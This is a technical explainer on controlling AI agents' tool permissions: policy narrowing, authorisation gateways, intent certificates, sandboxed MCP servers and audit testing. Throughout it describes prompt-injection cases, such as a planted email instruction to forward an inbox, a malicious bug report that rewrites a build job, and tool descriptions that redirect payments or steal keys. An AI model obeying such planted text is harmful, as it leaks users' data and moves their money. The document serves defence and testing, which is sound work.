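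An agent often discovers what a task requires only after it starts. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The legitimate request for more access and the malicious one both come from text that the agent has read.

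Progent doesn't try to tell them apart by their wording. It checks whether a proposed policy would allow anything new. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P refuses. If no such call exists, P′ takes effect automatically. Otherwise P′ expands the permissions, and someone has to approve it.

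In the example, adding the email and Slack tools needs approval, but limiting Slack messages to the user's own account doesn't. Permission to email the stranger would need approval even if the planted text had fooled the model that writes the policy. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink.

The guarantee depends on the first policy and on the approvals. Progent treats the user's request, the checking code and whoever approves expansions as trusted. If the model's first policy is too broad, the solver won't detect it, because it only compares each policy with the previous one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that malicious tool results may lead Progent to loosen its limits during an update. The approval step prevents that only if the approver refuses. People are poor at refusing, as Anthropic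 found when most of its testers approved a dangerous command. However, Progent rarely needs approval, since only 6% of policy updates in its AgentDojo tests were expansions.

An organisation can add permanent rules that override the ones the model generates for a task. These can forbid a tool whatever the model writes, but a permanent rule that carelessly gives general permission to use a tool also cancels any narrower rule for the task.

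### Decisions made away from the agent's machine

Progent can run inside the agent's own software. Kodathala objects that an attacker who takes over that software may also take over the check. aiAuthZ, the gateway with four user roles, keeps the policy and the users' secret keys on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change them.

The gateway first checks who is making the request. The user's software signs each message with a secret key, and the signature covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a timestamp and a random number. The gateway rejects a message if the signature is wrong, the timestamp is more than five minutes off, or the random number has been used before. Every tool call must then include the identifier of the latest verified message, which expires after a set time so that an agent can't keep using a person's authority long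 after that person has gone.

The gateway then checks the user's role, then the arguments, and finally how often the user's workspace has called that tool. The argument rules can limit file paths, web addresses, email recipients and the amount of data written. Under the default policy, for example, an ordinary member can't fetch any web address until an administrator lists it.

An administrator writes this policy, and aiAuthZ relies on the administrator, the gateway's machine and the secrecy of the users' keys. If the policy contains a mistake, the gateway enforces it. Signatures don't stop the attack in the landlord's letter, because the agent reads the letter while working for the real user. Stopping that attack takes a rule on the tool call's arguments, such as a list of known payees. The administrator then has to keep the list up to date, or the gateway will refuse legitimate payments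 to new payees.

Each log entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash. To detect that, the operator has to store the latest hash somewhere else at regular intervals.

### Limiting calls to what the user asked for

A list of known payees is the same for every task. Zhu and Wang instead limit each call to the user's current request. Their gateway turns the request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the actions, resources and amounts that the request covers.

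Suppose a user asks for a new entry dated yesterday with an amount of 23.50. The gateway writes a certificate that covers one new draft entry with that date and roughly that amount. It uses only the user's authenticated message to write the certificate, so an attached document can't add anything to it. If the agent then submits 2,350, the gateway refuses the call, even though the agent's role lets it create entries of any size.

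Before the model chooses a tool, the gateway uses the certificate to hide tools that the request doesn't justify. When the model makes a call, the gateway compares the call's arguments and likely effects with the certificate, then runs the call, refuses it, asks the user to clarify, or holds it for review. A request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks needs two certificates, and the gateway issues the deletion certificate only after the user has picked a record.

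Administrators write the standing policy, and a set of rules or a language model writes the certificates. The model doesn't have to be completely reliable, because a certificate can only remove permissions that the standing policy grants. But the gateway relies on the standing policy, the separation between the user's message and other text, and each tool's description of its own effects. A certificate that is too broad may let the agent do something the user didn't request, within the standing policy, and one that is too narrow stops the task.

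Other designs set limits at different levels. According to Parkinson and colleagues, MiniScope arranges permissions in hierarchies and enforces the authority a task needs, while AgenTRIM restricts the tools available at each step. Restricting tools would not, by itself, distinguish standing order 6 from standing order 7. PAuth authorises single operations, so a request to send Bob $100 permits only that transfer. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, also warn of the opposite fault, in which an agent fails to use a tool its task requires.

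### How well the checks work

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The table gives the main results, including those on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a second collection of simulated attacks.

| Test | Models | Attack success, without and with the check | Harmless tasks completed, without and with | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo, 2025 | GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change | Not reported |
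| Progent on ASB, 2025 | GPT-4o | 70.3%, 3.9% | Little change | Not reported |
| Progent on AgentDojo, retested by Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, Sonnet 5 writing policies | Not measured | 87.6%, 87.6% | Not reported |
| aiAuthZ on AgentDojo's banking tasks, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3 Flash | 0%, 0% | 100%, 80% | At most 0.03 ms per decision, in a separate test |
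| Intent certificates on 34 purpose-built tasks, 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next-80B | No comparison; 0 of 198 with the check | No comparison; 0 of 108 with the check | 10 to 50 seconds for the slowest 5% of runs |

#### Progent in 2025

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o was much easier to fool than current models. Progent also approved every expansion automatically in those runs, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the improvement came from the policies themselves. The initial policy alone cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed each expansion, though Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

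Shi and colleagues also tested attacks designed to get around Progent. One attack used planted text instructing the policy-writing model to allow every tool, another used a request to permit the tools the attack needed, and a third used text from an automated search for effective injections. Attack success rose only slightly, even with automatic approval. This is encouraging, but they chose the attacks to test their own defence, and the attacks were aimed at 2025 models.

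#### Newer tests of Progent

AgentDojo's standard attack no longer works on many newer models. It failed against Sharma and colleagues' agent even without a defence, so zero successful attacks with Progent would not have shown that Progent helped. They instead tested which harmful calls Progent would have allowed if the agent had requested them. They built 10,471 test calls from AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, including both necessary and unnecessary calls for each task, and submitted them to five defences.

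With Sonnet 5 writing its policies, Progent would have permitted the calls needed for 34 of 609 attacks, compared with 99 for a simple list of the tools each task needs. In the rent task, Progent didn't block a rent of zero or 12,000 because its rule didn't fix the amount.

Sharma and colleagues also weighted each unnecessary call by its potential harm, from 1 for looking something up to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. Progent allowed 10.3% of the weighted total, compared with 35.5% for the list of tools and 30.1% for Claude Code's auto mode. When the researchers stopped Progent from updating its policies, it allowed 16.1%.

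Progent's agent completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. AC4A, another system that writes a policy for each task, allowed a similar share of the weighted total (11.1%), but its agent completed only 50.5% of tasks. A policy can therefore block what a task needs without being stricter overall. When a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, wrote the policies, Progent allowed slightly more and its agent completed 5.2 percentage points fewer tasks.

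These figures are useful for comparing Progent with a plain list of tools, but less useful for ranking it against close rivals. About 73% of the labels marking calls as necessary or unnecessary are based on the researchers' own rules, and results varied between identical runs.

#### aiAuthZ

Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios. Claude Fable 5 refused all of them, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused only three. With aiAuthZ in place, no dangerous call got through for any model. Kodathala acknowledges that this result was guaranteed, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners and the test caller wasn't one. The test does show that a strict rule protects a weak model as well as a strong one.

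The AgentDojo test shows more about how aiAuthZ affects legitimate work. It covered 20 combinations of task and attack in each condition. aiAuthZ blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but no attack had succeeded even without it. Its list of known payees also blocked a legitimate first payment, which reduced completion of harmless tasks from 100% to 80%. Kodathala did not compare aiAuthZ directly with Progent, so nobody yet knows how much security the separate machine adds when both systems have the same rules. The 0.03 ms delay covers only the decision, and a gateway on another machine also adds a network trip.

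#### Intent certificates

The certificates have the weakest results. No unsafe action went through in 198 trials, but the agents completed none of 108 harmless tasks without review. In 36 cases they produced a draft for a person to check. In another 67, the agent's model made a malformed call, so the models account for much of the poor completion rate.

The certificates alone don't explain the lack of unsafe actions, either. The underlying system already held risky changes as drafts, and in a separate test of 176 scripted tasks it executed nothing unsafe even without certificates. In the 198 trials, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the user's request, and a tired reviewer might approve one.

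Most of these errors came from missing or weak limits on amounts. In another test, the three models identified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang also applied a stricter check to the recorded runs. It would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts, but also reduced the number of useful drafts from 36 to 15. The long delays came mainly from the models, since the gateway took less than half a millisecond in 95% of the scripted tests.

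The 2026 tests of all three designs used fixed attacks. An attacker who knew the policy would look for harmful calls it permits, and these may be easy to find when the tool runs programs.

### A policy for a build tool

Most agents don't need to start programs, but a coding agent has to build and test its work. Suppose Ana's agent has a tool called run_build, which takes a project, a branch (a separate line of work within the project) and a target. The target is a named job in the project's build file, which lists the commands for each job. Ben writes this policy:

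```text
forbid run_build when branch == "release"
allow  run_build when project == "notes" and target in ["test", "docs"]
refuse everything else
```

As in Progent, a "forbid" rule takes priority over an "allow" rule.

| The agent's request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Project "notes", branch "main", target "test" | Allowed | It matches the "allow" rule and no "forbid" rule |
| Project "notes", branch "release", target "test" | Refused | It matches both rules, and "forbid" takes priority |
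| Project "notes", branch "main", target "test", after the agent has changed the build file | Allowed by mistake | The arguments are the same as in the first request |

In the last case, the agent has read a malicious bug report and followed its instruction to change the commands listed under "test" in the build file. Ben's policy checks the job's name, but the build file determines what the job does. Because that file is executable configuration, the agent's permission to edit it is in effect permission to launch programs.

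Ben could stop this attack by forbidding the agent to edit the build file, or by having the gateway compare the file's fingerprint with an approved one. But the agent's normal work includes writing code and tests, and the "test" job runs those too. No rule about the arguments of run_build can separate a good test from a malicious one.

Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of several calls as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Editing a file and running a test are each reasonable alone, and the harm comes from doing one after the other. A gateway could refuse builds once the agent has read text from outside the company, but an agent that fixes reported bugs reads such text constantly, so this rule would often block its work.

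Tightening a policy can also introduce mistakes, which *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes can either create vulnerabilities or break legitimate functions. Zhu and Wang's gateway has a shadow mode, which records the policy's decisions without enforcing them. Ben could use a similar mode to find targets he forgot to list, but it would record the malicious build as an ordinary permitted call. He should therefore assume that the agent will eventually run hostile code through a permitted target, and give the build process no secrets and only the access it needs.

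## Restricting what a launched program can do

A gateway can check the key, role, approval and arguments of every call and still start a program that does harm. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious MCP server for Google Maps whose tool descriptions look ordinary. When an agent asks for the details of a place, the server sends the request to an attacker's address instead of Google's. Someone who had read only the server's launch command would have had no reason to refuse approval.

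A legitimate program can cause similar damage through a flaw. Microsoft's MCP server for Azure, its cloud service, had a flaw that let an attacker supply a web address where the server expected a resource name. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* explains that the server then sent its own access token to that address, and the attacker could use the token to reach the same Azure resources as the server. Microsoft released a fix in March 2026.

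An operator can limit this kind of damage by restricting which programs the gateway will start and what each one can reach while it runs.

### Why a list of command names is a weak filter

An attacker limited to the seven commands on LiteLLM's allowlist can still run almost anything. Four of the commands (python, python3, node and deno) are interpreters, which run whatever code someone gives them. Two more, npx and uvx, fetch a package and run it. The last, docker, starts a container from any image the caller names and can give that container access to the host's files. According to Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM also compares only the last part of the command's path with the list, so any program with an allowed file name passes the check.

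A list of allowed command names would be a real restriction if each program on it did one narrow job. But most MCP servers are scripts or packages, so a useful list has to include interpreters and package launchers.

The developers of Flowise, an open-source visual editor for building AI workflows, tried to solve this by filtering the arguments as well. In March 2025 they let users define their own MCP servers, which Flowise started without a sandbox. Flowise then had no role-based access control and didn't require a login by default (GitLab's *GHSA-6933-jpx5-q87q* (2025)). The developers later permitted only five commands, all of them also on LiteLLM's list, and added checks on file paths, shell punctuation and a few environment variables.

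The filter kept failing. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) recorded that some options made a permitted command run code of the user's choice, and scored the flaw 9.9 for severity. The developers blocked those options, but in June OSV's *CVE-2026-56274* (2026) recorded that the block list was incomplete. Researchers then found that an environment variable could have the same effect as a blocked option, a gap now listed in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-69263*. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-73601* (2026) added more environment variables and arguments that the filter missed. Version 3.1.3 fixed the last two flaws.

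Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* explains why more filtering was unlikely to help. The firm's original method used the feature as intended, by asking a package launcher to fetch and run a package. Rules about punctuation or options cannot distinguish a good package from a malicious one. The firm's researchers chose not to report the environment-variable gap they found because they expected an endless series of such fixes.

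Flowise's developers had replied that they wanted to "limit what we know is bad" without removing a feature that people used. That is understandable, but blocking only what is known to be bad reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults. It also damaged the feature, because Model Context Protocol's own example of a local server uses one of the blocked options, which confirms a package's installation automatically.

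OX Security's *Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) & Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625)* reports that Upsonic, another AI system, had a filter similar to Flowise's and that it failed for a similar reason.

Obsidian Security also found that a harmful program could start without a malicious user. Flowise users share workflows as files, and a file can include an MCP server's configuration. When someone imported such a file, Flowise started the server to list its tools in the editor. The person was authorised to import the file, so a role check would have allowed it.

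### Choosing a reviewed template by name

Instead of accepting a command, a gateway can offer a catalogue of fixed launch templates. OX Security suggested something close to this for the MCP kits. The template for the notes server might look like this:

```yaml
id: notes-reader
image: notes-server 2.4.1, with the hash of its contents
program: /app/notes-server
arguments:
  folder: one of [team-a, team-b]
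  max_results: whole number from 1 to 100
network: the notes service only
secret: a short-lived token that can read notes
```

In her request, Ana names "notes-reader", picks a folder and gives a number. The gateway builds the command itself. She can't name another program, add an option or set an environment variable, because the request has no field for any of these.

The arguments are typed, meaning the template fixes what kind of value each may have. A choice from a list or a number within a range is easy to check. A free-text argument would bring back Flowise's problem, because the program might read the text as an option. InfoQ advises developers to pass arguments as separate items instead of joining them into a line for a shell. Of 30 flaws reported in MCP deployments in the first sixty days of 2026, InfoQ counts 13 in which a caller's input reached a shell or a code interpreter. Passing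 arguments separately stops the shell from misreading them, but the program that receives them can still act on them.

The hash ensures that the gateway runs the code Carla and David reviewed. It should cover the libraries the program loads, which is easier when everything is in one container image. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a similar record for an MCP file server, with a version, typed parameters, limited permissions, an expiry time and the publisher's signature. It presents the record as an illustration, not a design ready for use.

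This greatly reduces flexibility. PulseMCP, a directory of MCP servers, listed about 6,000 in September 2025, and a company's catalogue might contain twenty. A developer who wants another server has to wait for a review. Security fixes are also delayed, because a pinned version keeps its known flaws until someone approves the next one. Docker's *MCP Security* promotes the company's own curated catalogue, which would save an operator some reviewing but means relying on Docker's judgement. For experiments, a disposable machine without valuable credentials is probably better than a looser catalogue.

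Changes to a template need the same two-person approval as a server entry, but reviewers can still miss a harmful package, so the other protections have to work even when the program is hostile. Model Context Protocol leaves isolating the program to whoever runs the server.

### A separate account

The simplest barrier is to run the program under its own operating-system account with few privileges. On Linux, the program then normally can't read the gateway's private files or the environment variables of the gateway's process. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a test in which agents rebuild existing applications, uses a dedicated account so that an agent can't copy the original source code.

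A separate account does not stop a program from using the network or reading files that every account on the machine can read. If several MCP servers share the account, each can read the others' files, so each server should have its own account. Starting a program under another account requires some privilege. It is better to give that privilege to a small launcher service than to the gateway, which handles requests from everyone.

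### A container or virtual machine

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel or the container software can therefore let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but it generally takes longer to start and uses more memory than a container. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends virtual machines for high-risk tools.

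Running a launched program in a container protects the gateway's secrets only if the gateway is outside that container. Many operators run Flowise in a container, often as root, and the programs it starts run in the same container. According to Obsidian Security, such a program could read every credential stored in Flowise and reach every connected service. The container may still have protected the rest of the machine, but the credentials were the more valuable target.

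Neither kind of isolation checks whether an action is legitimate. If the notes server has permission to delete notes, it can still delete them from inside a virtual machine.

### Limited file access

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a file tool that can read and write a user's entire home directory but needs only one project folder. The operator can run the tool's server in a container with access to only that folder, and make the folder read-only if the server never has to write.

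VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes a sandbox for individual MCP servers on macOS and Linux. A developer lists the places where a server may write, but can restrict reading only by listing forbidden places, so a folder of keys left off the list stays readable. When the sandbox is on, VS Code also approves the server's tool calls automatically, on the grounds that the environment is controlled. Automatic approval is questionable if the server can write to the project, because it could still delete the user's work.

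If the confined program can write to the project, it could add a launch entry to the project's configuration, and Ana's coding agent might later run that entry outside the sandbox with all her permissions. Launch files should therefore be read-only or absent from the folder that the program sees.

### Blocked outbound connections

In one of Bühler and colleagues' tests, a malicious server tried to steal an SSH key, which gives access to other machines. Without restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. With its network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With its file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

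A server that needs an outside service should be able to contact only that service. This restriction often breaks things at first. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* describes a sandbox that allows outbound connections by default, and warns that restricting them can interfere with package installation and calls to other services.

A network rule can also permit many more addresses than the operator intends. InfoQ publishes a sample rule meant to let an MCP server reach only the internal services it needs, but the rule permits encrypted web connections to about 16.8 million private addresses. On some networks, these would include the gateway's own management interface.

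Even under a tight network rule, data can still leave through the permitted destination. If the server may contact GitHub, for example, an attacker can collect stolen data in a GitHub account. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents' memory, leaves its container's network open because the agent has to call a hosted model, and its prompt tells the agent not to make other connections. The paper acknowledges that this isn't network isolation. A relay that forwards traffic only to the model would have allowed the necessary calls without relying on the agent to follow the prompt.

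### A clean environment

A new program normally inherits its parent's environment variables, which in a gateway often include provider keys. The launcher should instead start with an empty set and add only the variables that the template names. The set can seldom stay empty, because 79.6% of the servers that Bühler and colleagues analysed read environment variables. One server's developer told them that a permission to read the environment should specify the exact variables.

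The program can still copy any secret it receives. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends short-lived credentials to limit the damage. Some sandboxes keep the secret in a proxy, which adds it to the program's outgoing requests. *AgentKernel* (2026) lists one such sandbox, called nono. A hostile program can then misuse the credential while running but can't copy it for use elsewhere.

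### Resource limits

Limits on memory, processor time, disk space and the number of processes stop a faulty server from bringing down the gateway. They also make the machine less useful for mining cryptocurrency, which the intruders in Microsoft's case planned to do. They do little to prevent theft, since copying a key takes almost no time or memory.

A time limit on a program may not stop other programs it has started, which can keep running after it ends. RecreationWorld ends every process that belongs to the agent when the agent's work is over. This is much easier when the agent has a dedicated account.

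### Programs that run outside the sandbox

An agent's sandbox may not cover its tool servers. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands, and Anthropic states that the file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. Docker's sandbox for agents has a similar gap. According to Docker's *MCP gateway*, local stdio servers run on the host while the agent runs inside the sandbox.

Products also behave differently when the sandbox isn't available. On Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user installs Claude Code in a Linux environment. DreamBench-SWE records a failure and does not start the agent. Refusing to start is the right choice for any program the operator doesn't fully trust.

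### Declared permissions for MCP servers

Someone has to decide which files, addresses and variables each server needs. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, follows Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs. Each server comes with a short manifest of general permissions, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user approves specific ones, such as access to a particular folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container that allows only the access the user approved, and stops if the agent asks for a kind of access the manifest doesn't list.

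In the paper's example, an agent documents a code project with two servers, one for files and one for web pages. An attacker adds instructions to a tool's description, directing the model to overwrite each file and send its contents to a malicious site. The model may follow them, but the file server can only read the code, and the web server can only contact the documentation site.

#### Accuracy

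In the study, language models wrote manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers, based on each server's code and documentation. Outgoing network access was the most common permission, at 83.1%, followed by reading environment variables, reading files (74.1%) and writing files (49.3%).

The headline accuracy of 80.9% is 17 out of only 21 servers. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and about 71 never answered. Of the rest, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it, so the figure leaves those last four out. Even if the 21 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%.

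Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the automatic ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 individual permissions, or 96.4%. That figure is inflated because a typical server needs only a few of the 17 possible permissions, so most of the agreement is on ones it doesn't need. Getting the whole manifest right matters more for launching a server, and 28 of the 48 matched exactly.

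In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the automatic manifest left out a permission that the researchers had included. These errors were relatively safe, because a server with a missing permission fails and someone notices. However, no developer reported a missing permission, which suggests that some of them checked the manifests only briefly.

#### Attacks and delay

Bühler and colleagues also examined 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound could stop the attacks in eight and some of those in a ninth. It blocked the Google Maps server, for example, because the attacker's address wasn't on the list.

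The other five stayed within their permissions or never touched the system's resources. One was a time server whose description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. The payment server was allowed to make payments, so a sandbox had nothing to block. Stopping that attack requires checking the payment's recipient.

These results depend on good manifests and careful approval. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves, and one of them approved the permissions. An ordinary user who approves access to a whole home folder would get much less protection.

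AgentBound added little delay: between 89 and 433 milliseconds to a server's start, and on average less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards. These times exclude installing the package. AgentBound does this each time it sets up the container, before it blocks the network, so a malicious installation script would briefly have open network access. The operator could avoid this by building and reviewing the container image in advance.

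AgentKernel argues that sandboxes like these mostly enforce a single boundary between inside and outside. It proposes calculating a new list of permitted actions for every tool call, based on the agent's identity and where its information came from. This could catch some attacks that fixed permissions miss, but it needs reliable records of where each piece of text came from.

### Agyn's separate containers

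Agyn, the platform that controls access to agents by attributes and relationships, also separates an agent from its tools. Benkovich and Valkov write that each run gets a group of containers, each with its own files and processes. One holds the agent, and the others hold the MCP servers. Agyn puts a secret only in the container that needs it, usually a tool server's and never the agent's.

If an injected instruction makes an agent in Agyn print all its environment variables, the output won't include the token for the notes service. A malicious notes server can't read the agent's files or the tokens of other servers.

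Each run also gets a new network identity. By default, Agyn stops the containers and deletes the identity after five minutes without activity. The agent's saved files remain for the next run, so a harmful file can carry over.

The containers in a group still share the network interface that programs use to reach others on the same machine. A compromised server could probably connect to a neighbouring tool server and, if that server doesn't check its callers, use its token without reading it. An agent can also ask the notes server to misuse a token that the agent can't see. The policy on tool calls has to prevent such misuse, because hiding a token from the model only prevents its theft.

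### The same program in two places

Suppose the reviewed notes server contains hidden code that looks for secrets, copies what it finds and tries to stay on the machine. In one company, the gateway starts the server directly, under the gateway's own account. The gateway's environment holds every provider key, the master key and the connection string for the database.

In another company, a launcher starts the same program in a confined worker. The worker has its own account and container, read-only access to team A's notes, a connection to the notes service and a limited share of the processor and memory. It holds one token, which lets it read team A's notes for 15 minutes.

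| What the program tries to reach | Started directly by the gateway | Started in the confined worker |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keys | All of them | None |
| Master key and database | Both, including other users' stored tokens | Neither |
| Files | Everything the gateway's account can read or change | Team A's notes, read-only |
| Network | Every address the gateway can reach | The notes service |
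| Processor and memory | Most of the machine | A fixed share |
| Access after the operator stops it | Stolen keys work until someone replaces them, and changed files may start the program again | At most what remains of the token's 15 minutes |

The worker's 15-minute limit is weaker if the launcher keeps renewing the token, because the hidden code can read new notes for as long as the server runs, which might be months. The limit starts to matter when someone notices the code and stops the server.

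The program can also get around all of these barriers because the gateway reads its replies. The program can hide an instruction in a search result, telling the agent to use another tool to email the notes to a stranger. The worker has done its job by then, and only a check on the email call can stop the message.

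## Testing and auditing the restrictions

A gateway with well-designed roles, narrow keys and confined workers can still start programs for the wrong people if one route lacks its authorisation check. Palmer reports that Check Point's researchers therefore advise operators to confirm that users with limited roles can do only what those roles allow. They also recommend including gateways in penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

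### A grid of callers and routes

The most direct test is to send every kind of request as every kind of caller and compare the results with the permission table. A gateway with the five roles has seven kinds of caller: someone with no credential, someone with an invalid one, and the holder of a valid key for each role. The routes come from the inventory of requests and settings that can start a program. This example has twelve:

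| Route | Who should succeed | Should a program start? |
|---|---|---|
| Call an approved tool | Application, ordinary user, tool maintainer | Yes |
| Test the connection to an approved server | Tool maintainer | Yes |
| Preview an approved server's list of tools | Tool maintainer | Yes |
| Register a server | Tool maintainer | No, the gateway saves a draft |
| Change a server's command or environment | Tool maintainer | No, the gateway saves a draft |
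| Approve someone else's draft | Approver | No, the server starts when someone first uses it |
| Make another user a tool maintainer | Administrator | No |
| Create a key with more permissions than its owner's role | Nobody | No |
| Create a guardrail in Python | Nobody | No |
| Change a guardrail in Python | Nobody | No |
| Test a guardrail in Python | Nobody | No |
| Point a setting at custom Python code | Nobody | No |

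Testing each of the seven callers on each of the twelve routes takes 84 tests. Nine requests should succeed and the other 75 should be refused. Only five of the nine should start a program, so the other 79 tests should leave no new program running.

Suppose this gateway has LiteLLM's old flaw, and its two preview routes check the key but not the role. When the tester tries to register a server using the keys of the application, the ordinary user, the approver and the administrator, the gateway correctly refuses all four. But it starts a program for all four on each preview route, so eight tests fail. The tester can see that the role check is missing by comparing the preview rows with the "register" row. Testing with only the maintainer's key would not have revealed the flaw.

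Operators need to test invalid credentials separately, because LiteLLM's MCP endpoint once accepted any made-up string as a credential. They also need to test with the roles their product has. According to Obsidian Security, LiteLLM has an organisation administrator role between the ordinary user and the full administrator, and it skips its route checks for full administrators.

Testing each caller once on each route will miss some faults. The tester should also check that a maintainer can't preview an unapproved draft, that approvers can't approve their own drafts and that administrators can't promote themselves. Tests should include unusual requests too, such as those with the kind of malformed Host header that got past LiteLLM's key check.

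### Confirming that nothing started

An error message is weak evidence that a command was refused, because LiteLLM's preview could report a failed connection after the command had already run. The tester therefore has to check the host as well as the reply.

Testers can do this safely on a copy of the gateway that holds only dummy secrets. Each request names a harmless program that writes a uniquely named file, and the tester lists the host's processes before and after. The file reveals code that the process lists would miss, either because it finished before the second listing or because it was Python code that ran inside the gateway's own process. Since some products start a saved command only when an agent next becomes active, the tester should also use an agent, restart the gateway and check again.

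The five tests that should start a program show whether the monitoring works. If it misses those launches, the lack of recorded launches in the other 79 tests is not evidence that no program started. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes validating and securing monitors among its ten voluntary practices.

Horizon3.ai sells a test for the LiteLLM attack that combines two flaws. *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* advises customers to run the test, upgrade, and then run it again. This is a good check for a known attack, but the grid can also find a missing role check that nobody has reported.

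### Testing changes over time

A gateway that passes all 84 tests may later fail one after an upgrade or a change of staff, so several kinds of change need their own tests.

A build script can compare the gateway's full list of routes with the grid and stop the release if a new route has no row. The expected result for a new row is that every caller is refused until someone decides to allow access.

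To test whether removing a role takes effect, the tester removes Carla's maintainer role but leaves her key valid, then uses the key to request a preview. The gateway should refuse. A launch already queued when she lost the role should also fail. Shajari addresses this problem with numbered versions of an agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues propose a similar test in which a user gives an agent database access for an hour and revokes it after 45 minutes. Queries before the revocation must succeed and one at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has stored its credentials. The tester also has to decide what should happen to a query still running when access is revoked.

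Another test restarts the gateway without its authentication settings. The gateway should fail closed, either by refusing to start or by refusing every caller.

Upgrades should be tested with data saved by the old version. Before upgrading a copy of the gateway, the tester saves a server entry that the new version should forbid. The tester then upgrades the copy, restarts it and checks that the entry's program doesn't run. The tester should do the same check after restoring an old backup, because the backup can bring back deleted entries and roles.

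Agents can also change themselves, for example by installing a plugin or registering a tool server. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credential to a hash of its instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels the credential. This is a research direction, and an agent whose memory changes constantly would keep losing access. For launches, a hash of the tool list alone may be more practical.

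### What to record for each launch

Each attempt to start a program should leave a record, whether or not the gateway allows it. For an allowed launch, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:02:11Z",
  "route": "call approved tool",
  "key_id": "k-118",
  "agent": "issue-summariser",
  "user": "ana",
  "entry_fingerprint": "F7",
  "author": "carla",
  "approver": "david",
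  "decision": "allowed by rule 4",
  "host": "worker-2",
  "process_id": 48213
}
```

The audit log should identify which key was used without containing the key itself. Red Hat's *MCP security logging and runtime security measures* recommends recording the user or token, the time, the tool and its parameters, with sensitive information removed. Surapani and colleagues suggest also recording the user's original instruction, the chain of agents that passed it on, and the sources that influenced the tool call.

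Suppose Ben notices a strange process on worker-2. He looks it up in the log by process number and start time, because operating systems reuse process numbers. From the record, he learns that Ana's agent caused the launch, Carla wrote the program's entry and David approved it. He can then ask Ana what she requested and ask Carla and David why they trusted the program.

Ben should also compare the gateway's log with the operating system's record of new processes. If the gateway started a process that isn't in its log, the request probably came through a route that bypasses the check.

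Auditors cannot trace a launch to a person if the agent used that person's own credentials. Members of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, report finding AI assistants at private equity firms that sign in to email and shared documents with users' own credentials. Managers may not notice this problem. The security firm Bishop Fox cites a survey in which 82% of executives were confident that their policies stopped unauthorised agent actions, but only 21% could fully see agents' permissions, tool use or data access.

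A signature in a log can prove which key authorised an action, but Surapani and colleagues point out that it can't prove the person intended the result. A complete log is also a target for theft, because it may contain private instructions and documents. It should therefore be stored on a separate machine, where the gateway can add entries but not change them, with restrictions on who can read it.

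### Seven requirements for authorising agents

The grid tests launch permission, which is only part of what an organisation needs to control. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for authorising agents. They then rated three arrangements against them, including a single company that uses MCP with OAuth:

| Requirement | What it asks | Coverage by MCP with OAuth |
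|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The system can trace each action through a verified chain of people and agents | Partial |
| Explicit delegation | Each grant names its operations, resources, time limit and purpose | Substantial |
| Monotonic attenuation | No agent passes on more authority than it received | None |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent can learn by combining several tools | None |
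| Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task, and people can revoke it earlier | Substantial |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent check can stop or change each call | Substantial |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can secretly alter the record, and it leads to a person | Partial |

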